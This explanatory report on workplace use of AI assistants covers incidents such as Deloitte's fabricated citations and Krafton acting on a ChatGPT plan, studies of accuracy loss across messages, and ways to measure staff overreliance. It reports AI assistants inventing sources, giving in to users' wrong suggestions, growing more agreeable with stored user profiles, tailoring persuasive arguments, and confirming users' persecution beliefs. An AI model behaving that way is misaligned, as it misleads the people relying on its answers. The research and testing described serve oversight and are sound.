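The force already had a suitable check, a dedicated structure for validating intelligence, but Cooke found that some material in the written report had never passed through it. A quick look at a fixture list would have exposed the error about the match. He also concluded that confirmation bias, which makes people less likely to check claims that support what they already believe, had influenced the force's assessment.

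The force has since blocked all access to Copilot, LBC reported, but a ban wouldn't have stopped one of the false figures. The chief constable admitted that the figure of 5,000 Dutch officers deployed in Amsterdam was a "professional assumption". Compulsory validation might have caught both that error and Copilot's. The Home Affairs Committee also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, so a written prohibition might not have prevented its use.

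Relying on an assistant can go wrong even when the assistant invents nothing. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. The contract left the studio's leaders in operational control and let Krafton dismiss them only for cause. By May 2025, Krafton's finance team expected the company to owe about $192 million. Its chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover".

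Will (2026) described what happened next in her ruling for the Delaware Court of Chancery, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*. A colleague warned Kim that dismissing the leaders for cause would probably not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim turned to ChatGPT, which replied that the payment would be difficult to cancel. When he asked how to proceed if the two sides could not agree, it produced a plan that included taking control of the studio's publishing rights, appealing to fans and preparing material for a legal defence. Krafton "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations" over the next month and dismissed the three leaders on 1 July. The court found a breach of contract, reinstated the studio's chief executive and left any damages for a later stage.

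Kim rejected the answer he didn't want and acted on the plan that followed. A fact-check would not have helped much, because the plan was mostly a list of things to do. The process lacked a person with the authority to halt the plan until it had been checked against the operational-control clause. Krafton's lawyers took part, but according to the court they prepared documents that served the plan. ChatGPT's influence is hard to measure, since Kim was already considering dismissals before he consulted it and later deleted some of the relevant chats. Under the five questions, the dismissals belonged in the strictest grade because the potential cost was enormous and the contract made them hard to defend or undo.

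Deloitte Australia got into trouble for using AI on what looked like clerical work. Australia's employment department had hired it to review the computer system behind its welfare compliance rules. Deloitte (2025) told the finance department that, just before publication, its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house assistant to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format" citations using a list of sources and a style guide. The trouble probably came from completing the citations rather than formatting them, because completing a citation can mean supplying a fact, such as a missing title, and a language model will readily make up a plausible one.

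The report cited two books that their supposed author said did not exist, according to a journalist's enquiry that Rishniw, the department's deputy secretary, forwarded in *Urgent response requested* (2025). It also cited an article that apparently did not exist and gave the wrong title for a real one. Lawyers have similarly filed invented court citations. In each case, someone could have found the error by looking up the source.

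Deloitte had trained its staff to review outputs against source material. It first said that a review had corrected some errors and missed others. Six weeks later, Deloitte conceded in its *Apology* (2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department had approved AI only for analysing computer code, and Rishniw demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11. In October, Paoli (2025) reported in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that Deloitte would give a partial refund.

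Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. That may be so, but the department had paid for independent assurance, which is worth little if readers doubt it. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the department's page for the report, records a further round of corrections in February 2026. Formatting citations is dull work, but it needed checks and did not qualify for free use because of the harm an error could do.

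### How far better models move the line

The five questions help less if people misjudge what the assistant can do. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 test of this with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, then the most capable model available, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

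About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe in 18 steps, from brainstorming to marketing. In this group, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work than those without it. The remaining consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. The researchers chose this task because it was beyond GPT-4's ability.

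| Brand case | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Coherence of the written advice, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

A supervisor who judged the advice by its coherence would, on average, have preferred the groups that were wrong more often. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) explains that GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed a clue in the interviews, and that consultants tended to follow GPT-4 to the wrong conclusion. The group that received an introduction to prompting did worse than the group with GPT-4 alone, although the difference could be chance.

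The 2023 experiment is now out of date as a guide to what assistants can do. Current models, which can read files, run calculations and reason in steps before they reply, would probably solve the brand case. A deployer that still barred assistants from this kind of analysis because of the experiment's result would lose good advice. The experiment also can't show how often consultants meet a task that defeats the model, because the researchers deliberately chose one that would.

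The more durable finding is that experienced professionals did not notice that a task much like their usual work was beyond the model's ability. Better models make such tasks rarer, but not necessarily easier to spot.

In the invoice example, if p rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and nothing else changes, the yearly cost of errors falls from £325,000 to £187,500, slightly less than with staff alone. The break-even value of r falls from 61% to about 24%. But staff who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for them. If r slipped from 30% to 20%, errors would cost £207,500 a year, and staff alone would again be cheaper.

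A deployer should reassess which decisions the assistant may inform whenever the model changes, starting by testing it on past cases with known answers. A perfect score on 30 cases is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%, which may be acceptable for price disputes but too high for penalty clauses.

### Whether the decision needs a chat window

A chat window may be the wrong way to present information, even when an assistant is allowed to inform a decision. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries either a chatbot based on GPT-4o or a dashboard of charts and filters. Both used the same simulated factory data, including machine signals, alarms and maintenance records. Each manager made three decisions of increasing complexity.

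Managers reported less mental effort with the chatbot and finished the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither interface led to consistently more accurate decisions, and managers did not prefer the chatbot as the sole basis for later decisions. Their self-rated ability to work with data made no reliable difference, which gives little support to reserving chat for the staff who are most confident with numbers.

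Figliè and colleagues suggest that a dashboard keeps many figures in view at once, while a chat gives them one reply at a time, so the user has to remember them or scroll back. This is plausible, but the study's design can't isolate this effect. All participants did the tasks from easiest to hardest, so familiarity or tiredness may have contributed to the change. Of the 234 managers who entered the main study, 100 are missing from the results, mostly because they withdrew, ignored instructions or failed attention checks. A newer model might also do better on the complex task. The study measured only how far managers intended to rely on each tool.

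The results still support using chat to find information and a fixed display to compare it. The purchasing manager could ask the assistant to find every delivery term in the two quotations, then put the terms side by side in a table, with each entry linked to its source page. An empty cell in supplier A's column would show her a term she had forgotten to ask about.

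## Choosing and configuring the assistant

Some of the properties that lead people to accept a chatbot's wrong answers come with the model, and a deployer can mainly fix those by choosing a different model. Others depend on settings that an administrator can change in an afternoon. One such setting is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software places before every conversation and that staff normally don't see.

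| Property that invites reliance on wrong answers | What the developer can change | What the deployer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls when facts arrive over several messages | Training | Choice of model, how the assistant searches company files |
| The assistant gives way to wrong suggestions | Training | Choice of model |
| Stored notes about the user make it more agreeable | Training, design of the memory feature | Whether memory is on and what it holds |
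| A warm manner makes wrong answers more acceptable | Default tone | Persona settings, system prompt |
| Arguments fitted to the user are more persuasive | Default use of personal details | Which personal details the assistant receives |

### When the facts arrive one message at a time

The purchasing manager pasted both quotations into her first message. Many people instead start with a vague question and add requirements later, such as that the contract must be easy to cancel. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this reduces accuracy. They split about 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying a database and solving school maths problems, into pieces containing one fact or requirement each. For example, a problem about a man who renovates and sells a house became a question about his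 profit, followed by separate messages giving the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value.

A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. The assistant could attempt an answer at any point, and only its best attempt counted. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. Rewording explains little of this drop, because the models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message. GPT-4.1 wrote correct database queries 93% of the time from complete instructions and 46% of the time from instructions in pieces.

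Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared the best and worst runs. The best runs were about 16% worse than with complete instructions, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. An employee could get a good answer one day and a bad one the next after equally sensible conversations. The models tended to guess at missing facts, propose a full solution too early and then build on it even when later messages contradicted it.

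These figures are out of date, since the models date from 2025 or earlier. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test on five models, including two newer ones. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. This suggests that the problem is smaller in newer models but still present. The point losses can't be compared with the 39%, which is a relative drop. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions but did not have the smallest loss, so a buyer who compares only scores on single questions may pick the wrong assistant.

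Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies mislead it. They replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model answer the final message again. On tasks with a definite right answer, this corrected 303 of 595 failed conversations but made 195 of 1,329 successful ones fail. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a model can give a different answer on a second try. The result gives some support to starting a fresh chat, which a later section covers, but also shows that earlier replies often contain something useful.

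Many workplace assistants search company documents before they reply, but this doesn't solve the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models with seven search methods on 750 questions that required facts from more than one passage. Spreading a question over several messages lowered answer quality by 11.7% when the software searched using everything the user had written so far. The loss was 16.3% when it searched using only the latest message, although one keyword-based method did better with only that message. The search method that worked best on complete questions lost the most points when questions were spread over several messages. A deployer can ask a supplier which text its assistant uses for searching, and some products may let an administrator change it.

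Newer models show similar losses on medical tasks. In *Hx2Dx* (2026), every model diagnosed patients less accurately when it had to obtain the facts through conversation than when it received the full case. This included GPT Luna 6, which had the highest accuracy on full cases, at 83.9%. Part of the gap comes from the difficulty of knowing what to ask, since a full case may include a test result that reveals the diagnosis. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. This is weaker evidence, because the follow-up questions may have been harder.

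Developers can reduce the loss through training. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), extra training raised a small model's accuracy on instructions given in pieces from 44.7% to 71.7%. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) got significant improvements by training a model to keep a short running summary instead of rereading the whole conversation.

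Deployers have weaker tools. Laban and colleagues found that a system prompt warning the model that information would arrive gradually improved performance by only about 1%. Reducing the randomness with which the model picks words didn't make conversations reliable. Having the software repeat all the user's earlier messages at every turn improved performance by 15–20%, but the model still did worse than when it received all the instructions at once.

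Laban and colleagues simulated all of their users, and each simulated user supplied exactly one new fact at a time. The researchers think real conversations go worse, since real users also misunderstand terms and give up in frustration. But a real user may spot a bad guess and correct it, which the simulated users did not do.

### When the user suggests a wrong answer

Employees also suggest answers of their own. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, studied the effect on 17 models with a method they call "stick-or-switch". They first gave the model a multiple-choice medical question with two options, one of them right. If it chose correctly, they introduced a wrong option in each later message and asked it to stick with its answer or switch. In a second version, they removed the right answer, so the model should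 have chosen "none of the above" and kept that answer.

The table gives the results for GPT-5.2, the most recent model in the study.

| Source of questions | Right answer, all options shown at once | Right answer, kept to the end | "None of the above", kept to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 90.5% | 89.8% | 69.5% |
| Published case reports | 78.5% | 76.2% | 49.0% |
| Indian medical entrance exams | 84.0% | 81.5% | 48.8% |

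GPT-5.2 rarely gave up a right answer. Older models gave up right answers much more often. On the case reports, GPT-4o's score fell from 69.2% to 52.5%. But when every option was wrong, GPT-5.2 had accepted one by the end in about half the questions from two of the three sources.

A shorter test shows that GPT-5.2 did not agree with everything. After correctly rejecting one wrong option, it accepted the right answer 89–93% of the time and another wrong one 4–21% of the time. GPT-4o accepted the wrong one 15–53% of the time. But even a low rate adds up over a conversation. An assistant that accepts one wrong suggestion in ten will accept at least one in about a third of conversations that contain four wrong suggestions (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%).

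The purchasing manager would face this problem if no supplier could deliver by her deadline. The assistant might say so at first, but choose one after she asked about suppliers C, D and E in turn. The size of the risk in the workplace is uncertain, because Guo and colleagues used exam-style questions, had the models answer without writing out their reasoning, and explicitly invited them to switch answers. The section on human review covers whether staff benefit from an assistant that argues back.

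### What memory does to agreement

Many assistants have a memory feature that takes notes on a user from past conversations and adds them to new ones. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested how such notes affect advice. For two weeks, 38 students asked a chatbot whatever they normally would, sending an average of 90 messages each.

They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, all cases in which the forum's members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the poster had done anything wrong. The models answered with no background, with a student's conversation history, or with a short profile that a language model had written from that history. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

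| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with conversation history | Change with stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that context made four of the five models more agreeable, and that the stored profile had the largest effect. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Some models also became more agreeable when given long, unrelated conversations instead, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the length of a chat may matter as well as its content. GPT 5.1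 was the exception among the five models, which suggests that the effect is not inevitable.

In a second test, two of the models explained political topics. Their explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer those views from the conversation. By analogy, an assistant with a month of messages in which the purchasing manager praises supplier B could slant its description of a new quotation in B's favour.

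The percentages may not apply to purchasing decisions. The dilemmas were about private life, the participants were students, and commercial memory features may work differently from the one built for the study. GPT-4o graded the replies and agreed with the majority of three human graders in 81.5% of a sample. Still, increases of 33 and 45 points are large enough that a deployer shouldn't leave memory on just because it is the supplier's default.

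A sensible starting point is to turn memory off for decisions that staff may make only with checks. Staff then have to restate their requirements each time, and if they do so piece by piece, the assistant's accuracy may fall for the reasons Laban and colleagues found. The deployer can reduce what staff have to restate by putting shared facts, such as standard payment terms and the minimum notice period, in the system prompt.

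If memory stays on, it should hold facts about the job, not opinions about the person or the options. "Reports costs in pounds" is probably harmless, but "prefers supplier B" and "is an experienced negotiator who trusts her instincts" encourage the assistant to agree with the user. Nobody has tested this distinction, but it is easy to apply. Jain and colleagues also suggest showing users which stored details the assistant used for each reply and letting them control how much it personalises.

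### Politeness, warmth and tailored arguments

An assistant's manner can change how people treat an answer even when the content stays the same. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found in nine studies with 450 participants that people relied 30% more on answers that began with a polite phrase such as "I'm happy to help!" and judged the model more competent. If a model opens every reply this way, the phrase doesn't indicate whether a particular reply is right.

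Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested the effect of a chatbot's warmth when people could easily check its answers. They gave 199 people six hard factual questions, each with the chatbot's answer already on the screen and a button that opened a Google search. Three of the answers were wrong. Half the participants saw neutral answers. The rest saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing line.

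Warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with a chatbot's wrong answer. It did not significantly reduce their accuracy. Both results are possible because each question had four options, so a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Warmth also did not significantly change how often participants looked elsewhere. The statistical evidence for the effect on agreement was only moderately strong, so this one experiment is not conclusive.

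How much participants checked depended mostly on the person. Browser extension records show that 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit such sites. Pyae's survey found no relationship between trust and checking, but the browsing records deserve more weight because they show what people did. However, Yazan and colleagues asked about trust after the task, so doing the task may have affected the answers.

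Tailoring an assistant's arguments to the user seems to have a stronger effect than tailoring its style. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank the shares of three drug companies, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The researchers told GPT-5.4 which ranking to defend and chose shares that investors could reasonably rank in any order. For some participants, GPT-5.4 matched its style to their personality, and for some, it tied its arguments to their work, income, household and values, using the same evidence about the companies.

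| | Changed their ranking without it | Changed their ranking with it |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments tailored to the person | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Style matched to personality | 40.8% | 53.3% |

The difference for style was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Tailored arguments also moved people's rankings towards the ranking the AI defended. Participants noticed the tailoring and said it had influenced them more, but they did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or intelligent.

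Since no ranking was wrong, this was influence rather than overreliance. The AI was also set up to advocate, which a workplace assistant usually isn't. But an assistant that knows a manager's bonus targets could justify a poor recommendation in the terms she finds most persuasive. The deployer can prevent some of this by withholding personal details that the task doesn't need. To compare two suppliers, the assistant needs the delivery deadline but not the manager's age, pay or performance goals.

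The deployer can limit the assistant's warmth by choosing the plainest persona available and writing a system prompt that rules out praise, emojis and expressions of enthusiasm. This takes little effort, but it won't make the assistant seem cold or impersonal. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' study 4.8 out of 7 for warmth.

### Why users' ratings are a poor guide

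Developers have a commercial reason to build assistants that people like, and they train models partly on human ratings of replies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined where this can conflict with users' interests. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments or act in ways that did not reflect their values.

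Among the severe problems, potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, appearing in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In some of these, the assistant confirmed users' theories that others were persecuting them. The study mostly measured the potential for these problems, because chat logs rarely contain evidence of what a person later believed or did. Exceptions included users who sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it.

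The finding about ratings matters more to a deployer. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. A model trained to predict which replies people would prefer, and to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones, also sometimes scored the more problematic reply higher. So a developer that trains on users' immediate approval may reward some of the behaviour it wants to remove.

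The conversations came from consumers, and the problems were concentrated in subjects such as relationships and health, so the rate of one in 1,000 can't be applied to purchasing or accounts departments, where it may well be lower. The point about ratings is more likely to apply at work, since employees can also enjoy hearing that they are right. A company that pilots two assistants and buys the one with more thumbs-up ratings may end up with the more agreeable one. It should compare how often each assistant led staff to the right decision, and use ratings only for matters such as speed and ease of use.

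### What developers say they are aiming for

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. The document also tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage reliance that isn't in their interest. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec also rules out flattery and says that a factual answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. Its guidance on reliance is mainly about emotional dependence and isolation from other people.

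Anthropic's standard is closer to the problem of workplace decisions, but it depends on what the user, rather than the employer, would endorse on reflection. The purchasing manager might be content to let the assistant read every penalty clause, but her employer might object because it would pay for a misreading. A deployer therefore has to state its own rules in the system prompt, for example that the assistant must name the contract clause behind each claim and must not recommend a supplier for an exclusive contract.

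These documents describe aims and don't establish how a model behaves. Sharma and colleagues note that developers often generate training material from such documents, but that human feedback remains central to training. HumanAgencyBench (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), an independent benchmark, tests some of the same aims. It uses simulated requests to check for behaviours such as asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user and encouraging learning. Support for users' agency was low to moderate overall and varied widely between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. The results predate the current models, and another language model did the scoring, so a buyer can use the benchmark as a list of things to test but not as a ranking of today's products.

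### What to settle before buying

A deployer should ask each supplier:

- Can an administrator turn memory off for everyone, or for particular teams, and see what kinds of information it stores?
- Which details about an employee does the assistant receive from other company systems?
- Can the deployer set the tone and write the system prompt, and can staff override either?
- When the assistant searches company files, does it use the whole conversation or only the latest message?
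- Has the supplier tested this version of the model on conversations, or only on single questions?
- Will the supplier give notice before it changes the model?

The answers narrow the choice, but the deployer still has to test the remaining products on its own past cases. It can present each case in three ways: with all the facts in one message, with the facts spread over four or five messages, and with a remark such as "I'm leaning towards B" when B was the wrong choice. It can then repeat the test with memory on. Each version needs several runs, because one good run is weak evidence when an assistant's answers vary.

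Suppose assistant X is right in 92% of cases when staff give it all the facts at once and 70% when they give them gradually, while assistant Y is right in 88% and 80%. If staff supply the facts gradually in 60% of their conversations, X will be right about 79% of the time (0.4 × 92 + 0.6 × 70) and Y about 83%. The deployer should buy Y, although X would score higher on a test in which each question contains all the facts. The deployer could estimate the 60% figure from a brief review of staff conversations during a pilot.

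The deployer should test the assistant with the settings it intends to use, since a new system prompt or a memory feature can change the results. The contract should guarantee enough notice of a replacement model for the deployer to repeat the same tests before staff start using it.

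## Measuring how far staff rely on it

Tests on past cases show a deployer how often an assistant's advice is right. They don't show what staff do with the advice, and in the invoice example the cost depended heavily on how many wrong answers staff accepted. Two measures describe this behaviour:

acceptance of right advice = right answers accepted ÷ right answers given

acceptance of wrong advice = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers given

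In the invoice example, staff accepted 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. A deployer needs both figures because a control that lowers one often lowers the other.

### Why the overall acceptance rate misleads

Software can easily report how often users accept advice, but the overall rate is a poor measure of how well they decide. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that is right in seven of ten two-option decisions and a user who accepts seven of its ten recommendations, an acceptance rate of 70%. If she accepts the seven right ones, all ten of her decisions are right. If she accepts all three wrong ones and rejects three right ones, only four are right. Accepting seven at random would make 58% of her decisions right on average.

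For decisions with two options, a deployer can work out the number of accepted errors from three totals. If A is the share of advice that staff accept, p the assistant's accuracy and F the accuracy of the final decisions, the equations in Schoeffer and colleagues give

accepted errors, as a share of all decisions = (1 + A − p − F) ÷ 2

In the invoice example, staff accepted 92.5% of all advice, so the result is (1 + 0.925 − 0.90 − 0.885) ÷ 2 = 0.07, or 70 accepted errors in 1,000 decisions. Small mistakes in the totals can change this result a lot. If an audit put final accuracy two points too low, the formula would give 80 accepted errors, and staff would appear to accept 80% of wrong advice instead of 70%.

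A single score for appropriate reliance can mislead in the same way. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. A deployer that saw only the overall score might have bought the explanations expecting them to help staff catch errors.

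Staff surveys measure reliance only roughly, even when the questions are about reliance instead of trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice.

### What a first answer adds

Someone who accepts a wrong answer may have believed it already. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a user's first answer matches the advice. The usual solution is to ask for an answer before showing the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, then count only the cases where the two differ:

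relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong first answer to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Suppose staff settle 100 two-option disputes, and the assistant is right in half of them.

| Advice | First answer | Cases | What staff did next |
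|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 30 | Kept their answer every time |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Switched to the advice in 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Kept their answer in 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Kept their answer every time |

Relative AI reliance is 12 ÷ 20 = 60%, and relative self-reliance is 18 ÷ 30 = 60%. Staff accepted 32 of the 50 wrong answers, or 64%. In 20 of those 32 cases they had made the same mistake on their own, and in the other 12 they switched from a right answer to the assistant's wrong one. The two groups need different remedies, because the first suggests that staff don't know the contracts well enough and the second that they give up sound judgments too easily.

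Schemmer and colleagues used these measures in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Among participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. They erred mainly by ignoring good advice, so a stern warning about AI errors might have made their decisions worse. However, the AI gave only a one-line verdict, and people may defer more readily in a conversation, as they did in the advice experiments by Jones and colleagues.

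Schoeffer and colleagues note that people asked for a first answer before seeing the AI's may cling to it, and that many real decisions don't begin with a first guess. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies, of which 20 asked for a first answer and 20 used laypeople or crowd workers, so published figures are a poor guide to how a company's own staff behave. A deployer can measure the effect of asking for a first answer by doing so in only half of its test cases.

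### Measuring reliance on estimates and documents

Some advice is a number that a user can follow partway. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Suppose the purchasing manager expects a change of supplier to cost £10,000. The assistant's estimate is £14,000, and she settles on £13,000. The weight is 3,000 ÷ 4,000 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Whether 0.75 is good depends on the true cost, so the deployer should average the weights separately for accurate and inaccurate advice. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. If she had started at £13,900 and ended at £13,700, the weight would be −2, which is a poor measure of her reliance.

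*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that measures like these fit chat assistants poorly, since a long reply can be partly right. For memos and summaries, a deployer can instead plant several errors in the assistant's replies and count how many appear in the finished document. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that used this method on summaries of a science article, with 11 false details available to the assistant. A participant whose summary repeated four of them would score 4 ÷ 11, or 36%.

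### Running a seeded-error test

Wrong answers are too rare in ordinary work to study easily. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, a random sample of 100 decisions contains about ten wrong answers. If staff accepted seven, the estimated acceptance rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 28 points either way. A seeded-error test deliberately adds wrong answers. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the fake phishing emails that companies send to see who clicks on them.

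A deployer could run the test in six steps:

1. Collect closed cases with known answers, such as old invoice disputes, and leave out any that the participants handled. Prepare one right and one wrong piece of advice for each case. Mistakes that the assistant has really made are best, since invented ones may be easier to spot. Each wrong answer should be plausible and serious enough to change the decision.
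2. Tell participants that the cases are closed and that the assistant may make mistakes, but not how many. This may make them warier than usual, so the test may understate everyday overreliance. The comparison between groups remains fair if everyone hears the same thing.
3. Assign people to groups at random. A control group uses the assistant as usual, and another group uses it with the new safeguard. If there are enough staff, a third group works without the assistant. Hunter and colleagues count people as over-reliant only if they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone, and this group shows how well people do alone.
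4. Begin with two practice cases and reveal the answers, as Schemmer and colleagues did, so that nobody fails because the screen is unfamiliar.
5. In each real case, have participants record their own answer, read the advice, ask any follow-up questions and record a final answer. For each person, the software picks at random which cases come with wrong advice, so that unusually hard cases don't distort the result. It reveals no answers until the end, because feedback during the test would change how much people rely on the assistant.
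6. Debrief everyone the same day. Show them the wrong advice they accepted and the right advice they rejected, since people who see only the traps may become too suspicious. Then delete the false answers from the chat history.

The deployer also has to decide how the assistant responds when a participant challenges a planted error. Liu and colleagues told theirs to defend the errors. A workplace assistant might admit the mistake, so letting it answer normally and recording whether it admits the error is more realistic. If the safeguard being tested is to make people give their own answer first, the control group shouldn't have to do so, and the trial has to use the simple acceptance figures.

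### Why not to plant errors in live decisions

Hunter and colleagues would allow some unannounced tests during real work, because people behave most naturally when they don't know they are being tested. In their main example, doctors use an assistant to draft emails to patients. About one draft in 1,000 contains a planted medical error, and the software stops the doctor from sending it. For very dangerous work, such as nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would run tests only in a training environment.

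The email example works because the software can block the one route by which the error would normally reach a patient. An error in a chat window can spread by many routes. The purchasing manager might read that a contract has no penalty clause and repeat this to the supplier by phone a minute later. No software could stop her, and her employer would have knowingly put the false statement into a real negotiation. Staff who know that some answers they get at work contain deliberate errors also have a reason to reject good ones. Hunter and colleagues warn that such tests could make employees anxious or drive them to unmonitored AI systems on the internet.

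Closed cases are somewhat less realistic but avoid these harms. They are also compatible with advice from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Its *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, which use deliberately misleading information to test whether human reviewers make a real contribution.

### A worked trial

Suppose a company tests a safeguard that makes staff open the contract before accepting the assistant's advice. It assigns 60 staff to use the assistant as usual and 60 to use it with the safeguard. Each person settles ten closed disputes, five with right advice and five with wrong advice, so each group sees 300 pieces of right advice and 300 of wrong advice.

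| | Usual settings | With the safeguard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 210 of 300 (70%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | −20 points |
| Accepted right advice | 285 of 300 (95%) | 264 of 300 (88%) | −7 points |

If all the answers are independent, the 95% margin of error for the 20-point fall is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 300 + 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.077

or about 8 points. But the answers aren't independent, because a trusting person tends to accept several wrong answers and a sceptical one very few. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8, and the margin rises to about 10 points. The safeguard therefore almost certainly reduced overreliance in the test, by somewhere between 10 and 30 points.

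The safeguard would probably make staff less accurate in real work, although it seems to have made them more accurate in the test. Half the advice in the test was wrong, and staff got 62.5% of decisions right with the usual settings and 69% with the safeguard. In real work, a tenth of the advice is wrong. At that rate, the accuracy formula from the invoice example gives 88.5% with the usual settings and 84.2% with the safeguard (0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.50). For every 1,000 disputes, staff using the safeguard would catch 20 more errors but reject 63 more right answers.

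At the earlier costs of £1,000 for an ordinary mistake and £4,000 for an accepted error, the yearly cost still falls from £325,000 to £308,000. The £17,000 saving is £17 per dispute, so opening the contract saves money only if it takes less than £17 of staff time. The yearly cost would also still be higher than the £200,000 that errors cost when staff work without the assistant.

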